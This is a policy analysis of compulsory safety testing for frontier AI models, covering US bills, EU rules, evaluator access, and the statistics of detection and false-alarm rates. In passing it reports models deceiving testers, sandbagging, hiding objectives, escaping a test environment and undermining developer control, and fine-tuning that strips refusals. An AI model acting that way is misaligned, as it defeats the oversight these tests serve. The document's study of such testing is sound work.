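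On 3 December, six tech companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for safety measures. By the end of the month, each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

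Voluntary arrangements can still improve models. Carvao reports that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. But companies do not always keep voluntary promises. Leading developers signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. In a tracker that CSIS cites, Anthropic earned a B– for keeping them, and the other leading developers earned a C or worse.

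The export order also gave developers a reason to cooperate, because it showed that the government could take a model off the market at short notice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a compulsory licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But neither the June order nor the September accord requires a developer to wait for permission.

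### Bills and drafts in Congress

Congress had passed none of the proposals below by early December. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Any unfinished bill lapses then, and its sponsors have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

| Proposal | Models covered | When tests happen | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10^26 operations | Developer must join the programme before release | Energy Department | Report to the developer |
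| Great American AI Act | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Regular audits | Licensed private auditors | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Large frontier developers | Audits | Private auditors | Government can block the model |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Undecided | In dispute | Government can block the model, developer can sue |
| Cantwell framework | Frontier models, with standards for open-source ones | Continuously | Government and outside groups | Undecided |
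| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Periodically | Registered private evaluators | Government can seek to block the model if the danger is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Before internal use and before release | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Private auditors | No licence to release |

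Most of these proposals concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also test for damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Act defines loss of control to include any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Taken literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100, so testers would find some loss of control in every model.

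The bill would require developers to take part in testing and to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, however. The Energy Department would report the risks it found, but the bill gives it no power to stop a release because of them. The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no later action.

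Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Large developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. CAISI would license private auditors to check the companies' safety practices.

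Bullock thought this was the best federal framework proposed by then, but found a serious gap in it. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the draft does not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safety measures inadequate. The draft would also override state laws on AI development, including those in California, New York and Illinois, for three years, so Bullock opposed passing it as written.

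In July the sponsors moved its central parts into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this version added an emergency power for the government and would have overridden fewer state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill again, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan reported that the main dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts, while Cruz later said he wanted one for "independent judges". The negotiators had published no text.

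Senator Maria Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, released a six-point framework on 7 October that would use both kinds of tester. An aide told Roll Call that tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security specialists, while outside groups might have the expertise to test whether a model deceives its operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework is not yet a bill, and its penalties are undecided.

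Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government would then have to convince a court that the danger was imminent before it could block the model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

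Imminent danger would be difficult to show before release. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but the danger may become imminent only when someone who intends harm gets access. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

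A blueprint from OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models by a deadline but would not let it block their release, according to a review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December.

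Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three serious ones now before Congress, ahead of the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

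### Computing power, revenue or ability?

A developer can calculate the computing power used to train a model before anyone tests it, so the developer and the regulator can know early whether the law applies. But computing power is only loosely related to danger, and the relation changes as developers find more efficient ways to train, because a new model below the threshold can then be as capable as an older one above it.

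Outsiders also find it hard to check the figure, because developers often keep it secret and others have to estimate it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. It listed about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that changed the debate in Washington, is not among the three. CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but that is probably too few companies, since Epoch's list relies on estimates.

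A revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, even if they have a dangerous model. Michigan legislators are considering a threshold based on spending instead. Their bill would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all their models in the past year. CSIS thinks the legislators had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train.

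A model's ability is closest to what regulators care about, and the Senate draft and Trump's June order both define the covered models by it. But somebody then has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. The EU avoids much of this problem by using 10^25 operations as a first filter and letting the Commission designate smaller models that pose similar risks. This combination seems better than any single threshold, although the Commission may not learn what a smaller model can do until after its release.

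Thresholds also need updating. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them would exempt more developers as computing becomes cheaper, but it would not extend coverage to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

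### A model inside one threshold and outside another

Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. The total is therefore roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations.

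This is three times the EU's upper threshold, so the company must evaluate the model before selling it in Europe. It is less than a third of the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so none of them applies, even though the company earns four times California's revenue threshold. The company could release the same model in California without publishing anything about its tests.

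Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The EU's rules and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover the model. California's main duties would not apply, because the start-up's revenue is too low.

### Every model or only the frontier?

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a much broader bill. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. One of those laws would have to ensure that the government reviews AI products' effects on safety, health, privacy and civil rights, and approves the products, before release. The tracker's summary does not limit this requirement to frontier models.

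The narrower laws leave out most of the faults that worry companies that build AI into their products. If a model invents facts about medicines in thousands of apps, the total harm may be large, but each incident would fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 and most of the bills in Congress are intended to prevent disasters that would mostly harm people other than the model's buyers, so they are a poor fit for the argument from manufacturing, in which a buyer wants to know whether a component works. The EU's rules are broader, since they also cover violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment.

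### Updates and fine-tuned versions

If a law applied only to new models, a developer could easily avoid it by calling each one an update, but requiring a full test after every small change would delay repairs. Most legislators therefore try to cover substantial changes without covering minor ones. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to define substantial changes.

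The computing power a developer uses for later training also counts towards California's threshold. If the company in the example kept training its model, and each update used 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the third update would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The model would then be above the threshold, even if no single update had changed its behaviour much.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who fine-tunes somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the example model, that threshold is 10^25 operations. But fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the customer trained on all of them five times, doing the same to the example model would take about 3 × 10^16 operations, or three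 billionths of the threshold.

Such a threshold can identify customers who have in effect built a new model, but not those who have removed a model's safeguards. The original developer can reduce that risk by testing how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards and by monitoring what customers do on its own service.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts the release of an open-source model as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the tests by giving a model away. The EU exempts open models from some documentation duties, but those above the 10^25 threshold must still be evaluated.

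Nobody can recall published weights, so if a law relies on audits once or twice a year, they could come too late. National laws also have limited reach. A foreign developer with no business in the United States could publish weights that Americans then download, even if no American agency had tested them.

### Use inside the developer

A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the damage that early versions of Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic.

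The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on deploying untested models would not cover internal use. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves some doubt about how far its duties apply to internal use. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, but it would not require a test before that use begins.

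Another approach is to prepare for an emergency. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This power could be used at any stage, but would help only if someone noticed the danger in time.

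The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by requiring government evaluators to test models before a company could deploy them internally. The law would need to define internal deployment, because developers have to run a model's training snapshots to test them. The evaluators would also need to work quickly, since the company's staff would be waiting to use the model.

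## What standards should the tests meet, and what does a pass show?

A law that requires tests before release must also define an adequate test, or a developer could comply by asking its model a few easy questions. The most detailed official attempt at a definition is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) released in July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most capable models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. Developers that do not sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

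### The elements of a testing standard

Testers need a written statement of the risks before they can design a test. The EU code names four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). For example, Meta's safety policy describes an AI system breaking into a fully patched company network without human help (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). This scenario is easier to test than a general "cyber risk" because testers can build such a network and see whether the model gets in.

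According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the skills of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. The code's examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools, better prompts and further training. The institute compared this requirement with what eight developers reported about their tests, and found that at least one counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Two developers could therefore report very different scores for equally capable models unless the standard fixes the number of attempts.

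The number of tests matters as well. Suppose a standard required that fewer than 1% of attacks on a safeguard succeed. By the 3/n rule, 300 attacks without a success would meet this requirement with 95% confidence. Two successes in 300 would not. The observed rate would be 0.7%, but the upper bound would be 2.1%. Either result applies only to attacks like those in the test, but a real attacker will use whichever technique works best.

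A small sample has already led a reviewer to dispute part of a developer's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

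A result should also identify exactly what the testers tested. A standard could require a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if any weight changes. Regulators could then tell whether the developer had released a later snapshot than the one outside testers examined. The hash would not cover the filters, tools and instructions around the model, so the developer would have to record those separately.

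Test results go out of date, so a standard needs to define when to test again. The EU code calls for testing throughout a model's life and continued checks that safeguards work. Some companies have set more precise triggers. The South Korean internet company Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used both fixed intervals and increases in computing power as triggers. A standard could add new tools and wider access.

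Finally, developers could publish forecasts of how a model will behave, as OpenAI's researchers did when they registered predictions for GPT-5.4. Regulators could compare the forecasts with what happened after release, then give that developer's next tests more or less weight based on how accurate the forecasts were. Few developers do anything similar. Cotra argues that companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, so plans to "audit" such claims may be premature.

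### What the EU code leaves open

A developer that signs the code has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. After release, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports can help the regulator find what the earlier tests missed.

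The code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art testing methods, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with a simpler one. This requirement should stay current longer than a fixed list of tests would, but somebody has to decide what counts as the state of the art, and in a dispute the developer will often know more about it than the regulator.

A bigger weakness is that the code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this judgement depends partly on the two models performing comparably on benchmarks. But models with the same score can behave differently, as OpenAI found with its test prompts on extremism.

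### CAISI and international standards

CAISI has concentrated on how to run tests. In January 2026 it published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A NIST report the next month, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. A regulator usually cares about accuracy on the wider range, but estimates of it have a larger margin of error because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers chose. Neither document is compulsory or sets a pass mark.

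The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can be certified under it without any of its models passing a safety test.

Other standards, including those planned under the White House accord and the SAFE AI Act, are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit research lab plans to use AEF-1 to document its work at OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says there are no standards yet for evaluators who work inside a company.

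### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Without an official pass mark, the most important thresholds are the ones developers set for themselves. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies in 2025 and scored each on 65 criteria. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it described the practice to the highest standard. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

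Most of the thresholds were vague. A typical company promised stronger safeguards if a model gave attackers "meaningful uplift", without defining how much help was meaningful. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds of danger. OpenAI did better by setting one for AI that improves itself. Its threshold was progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable limit on how often attackers could get past a safeguard.

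Some thresholds also depended on competitors. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. This may be true of one release, but if every company follows the same rule, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

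Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on how often the company would test its models, while Anthropic received full marks and Naver 90%. Five companies scored zero on explaining how their tests would match the efforts of real attackers. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. The study assessed only what companies promised, so a careful company with a brief policy could score badly, and one that broke its promises could score too well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to sharing. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its score is out of date.

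A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore make much firmer promises without new science. But the same company would score only 39% on measuring risk and setting thresholds, so companies also need better methods there.

### Access and independence

Outside evaluators need to see enough of a developer's work to check its tests. Readers can rely on the evaluators' findings only if the developer cannot choose which ones are published. Developers gave outsiders more access during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

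In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessors, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September, but the agreements that OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. OpenAI gives four groups the models, data and records that it considers necessary for particular tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose size has been published, six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers'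 control. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to what OpenAI approves for each task |
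| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff outside an approved list |
| Redaction | Narrow categories that Anthropic set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
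| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are inadequate.

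Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, which lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This should keep rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its assessors can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

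Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to share its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this problem, because the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

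In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to restrain Anthropic at all, citing its small staff and its own disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank has no such power over its regulator. METR's record is some evidence against the charge of bias. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and criticised another part of the company's risk reporting in October, when Anthropic could still have vetoed publication. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, however well METR behaves. A law giving evaluators a right of access could solve that problem.

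Payment can also compromise an evaluator. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its work, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Even an independent evaluator is of little use without a good test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

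### Publish, correct or refuse

A rule can require a developer to publish its test results, fix the problems they reveal, or keep the model off the market.

Publication is the mildest of these. Buyers can use the results to choose a model, and other researchers can look for mistakes. An incorrect result does limited damage because people can dispute it. However, publishing the details of a dangerous ability might help attackers.

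If the rule requires corrections, the developer has to retrain the model or add safeguards, then test again. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily before it released GPT-6 Astra. According to its paper *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from tests that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards. A retest should include new questions, because a developer could otherwise train the model to pass the old ones without fixing the underlying problem.

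Refusing release gives the most protection from a dangerous model, but it also does the most harm if the test result is a false alarm. A regulator would therefore need stronger evidence to refuse release than to require publication, and would usually want a different kind of test to confirm the result first.

### What is a pass worth?

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models have a serious defect, and that a test detects 60% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are defective and 950 are sound. The test flags 30 of the defective models and 95 of the sound ones. The other 875 pass, and 20 of them are defective, so a pass lowers the probability of a serious defect from 5% to about 2.3%.

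Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier probability with new evidence, gives the same answer in general form:

P(defect | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of models with a serious defect, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps p at 5% and f at 10%.

| Detection rate | Probability of a defect after a pass | Probability of a defect after a fail |
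|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

At a 10% detection rate, the test flags defective and sound models equally often, so passing or failing leaves the probability that a model is defective unchanged at 5%.

A pass can even raise the probability that a model is defective. If the defect is a tendency to deceive testers, defective models may be better than sound ones at appearing safe. If a test flagged 2% of defective models and 10% of sound ones, a pass would raise the probability of a defect from 5% to 5.4%.

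With 60% detection, only 24% of the models that fail are defective. A regulator that refused release to every model that failed would therefore block about three sound models for each defective one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the defect could do.

A further test helps if it can find defects that the earlier one missed. If a model passes two independent tests that each detect 60% of defective models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, the probability that it is defective falls from 2.3% after the first test to about 1% after the second. If both tests always give the same result, the probability stays at 2.3% after the second.

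The initial 5% is also uncertain. If 20% of models had a serious defect, a model that passed once would still have a 10% chance of having one, twice the starting probability in the first example. A certificate that states only that a model passed is therefore hard to interpret. Testers should also publish their best estimates of the detection and false alarm rates, and say how they obtained them.

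### Measuring detection rates by planting faults

Testers seldom know what share of defects their tests find, because they would also have to know how many they missed. A chip maker can learn about missed defects from the chips that customers return. AI developers have less evidence, because they release only a few frontier models each year and keep changing both the models and the tests. A defect may also go unnoticed after release, particularly if few people report incidents.

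One way to estimate how many faults testers miss is to plant some and count how many they find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for ordinary software in the 1970s. If testers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 60%. If they also find six real faults in the same program, it probably has about ten real faults, four of them still undiscovered. The calculation assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find.

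An outside group could train a different fault into each of several copies of an AI model, such as a backdoor or a hidden skill at writing cyberattacks, and give other copies harmless extra training. The testers would receive all the copies without knowing which were faulty, with the same time and access as they would have before a real release. The share of faulty copies they flagged would be an estimate of their detection rate, and the share of harmless copies they flagged would be an estimate of their false alarm rate. Further training costs far less than building a model from scratch, though the developer would have to make sure that no faulty copy leaked.

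Researchers call models with deliberate flaws "model organisms". Anthropic has used trials with them as evidence about its own methods, according to METR's review of the company's 2025 pilot risk report. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Detection rates may therefore depend heavily on access. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the testers could not reliably identify the sandbagging models.

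Such exercises have used too few models to give a precise detection rate. If testers find 12 of 20 faulty copies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. In the example above, the probability of a defect after a pass could then be between 1.1% and 3.6%. If they find 60 of 100, the interval for the detection rate narrows to between 50% and 70%.

The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of planted faults. Suppose testers find 90% of crude faults and 10% of subtle ones. If they are tested on equal numbers of each, their detection rate is 50%. But if four in five real defects are subtle, they would find only 26% of real defects. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of fault, and avoid applying those rates to kinds that nobody has planted.

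Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training can leave recognisable traces in a model's internal activity. Anthropic warned that this might apply to its own near-perfect detection of sleeper agents. A high detection rate on planted faults is therefore weaker evidence about natural ones than a low rate is. If testers miss faults that another group planted with ordinary training methods, they have good reason to doubt that they would find a subtler defect that nobody intended.

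## What are the arguments for and against making the tests compulsory?

One argument for compulsory testing is that an AI model can harm people who never used it, such as hospital patients if the model helps someone attack the hospital's computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI in this respect with products such as toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the consumer. Because an AI developer and its customers bear only part of the harm, they have too little reason to pay for preventing it.

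Customers could reward safe developers if they could tell which ones were safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that customers rarely can from public information, because outsiders cannot see the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers also had limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models.

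Another argument for compulsory tests is that competition rewards haste. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies that pay little attention to safety may win in the short term but harm society later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could also devastate the whole industry by causing a disaster that turns the public against AI. The paper concludes that compulsory insurance might therefore increase developers' profits as well as public welfare, and the same reasoning applies to compulsory tests.

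Developers can also break or withdraw voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. The companies averaged 34% for helping outsiders find and report flaws, and half of them scored zero. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Six weeks later Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so a company may be cautious without a pledge, but nothing obliged Anthropic to do this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*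 (2026) adds that when one developer weakens its standards, the market pushes others to follow.

Some of the companies that would face compulsory tests have asked for them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring tests by qualified outsiders and letting the government block dangerous models. OpenAI asked Congress in September for national rules that include evaluation before release (Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, whose reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

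### When does an imperfect test pay?

Deming's rule compares the cost of an inspection with the loss it prevents, and assumes that the inspection makes no mistakes. Tests of AI models miss some defects and flag some sound models, so the rule needs two more terms. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious defect, d the detection rate and L the loss avoided by finding the defect before release. The test costs C. It wrongly flags a share f of sound models, and each false alarm costs K in delay. Testing pays if

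p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × K

With perfect detection and no false alarms, this becomes Deming's rule again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models have a defect that would cause $1 billion of harm. A test costs $5 million and wrongly flags 10% of sound models, and each false alarm causes a delay that costs $50 million. The expected cost of false alarms is 95% × 10% × $50 million, or $4.75 million, so testing costs $9.75 million per model. If the test detects 60% of defects, it prevents an average of $30 million of harm per model, for a net gain of about $20 million. If it detects 10%, it prevents only $5 million, for a net loss of about $5 million. Testing breaks even at a detection rate of 19.5%.

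On the same figures, a developer might not run a worthwhile test voluntarily. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the test with 60% detection would save it $3 million on average but cost $9.75 million. The developer would skip the test, although society would gain from it. The test would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least about a third of the harm.

When the possible loss is very large, the rule can mislead by seeming to justify a particular test when the loss justifies only caution in general. If a defect would cause $10 billion of harm, the rule gives a gain of about $40 million even for a test that detects only 10% of defective models. But this test flags sound models just as often, so it only picks one model in ten at random for further investigation. If that investigation reliably finds and corrects defects, the developer should investigate every model.

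### Delay and the burden on smaller firms

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) that compulsory approval would slow American developers down, because federal reviews take too long for products often built in months. Delay can also make people less safe if the new model behaves better than the one it replaces. In OpenAI's replayed office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as its predecessor, though it was also much better at hacking.

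A deadline for the tests would limit how long they delay a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, since an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing an extension if the testers find something specific to investigate.

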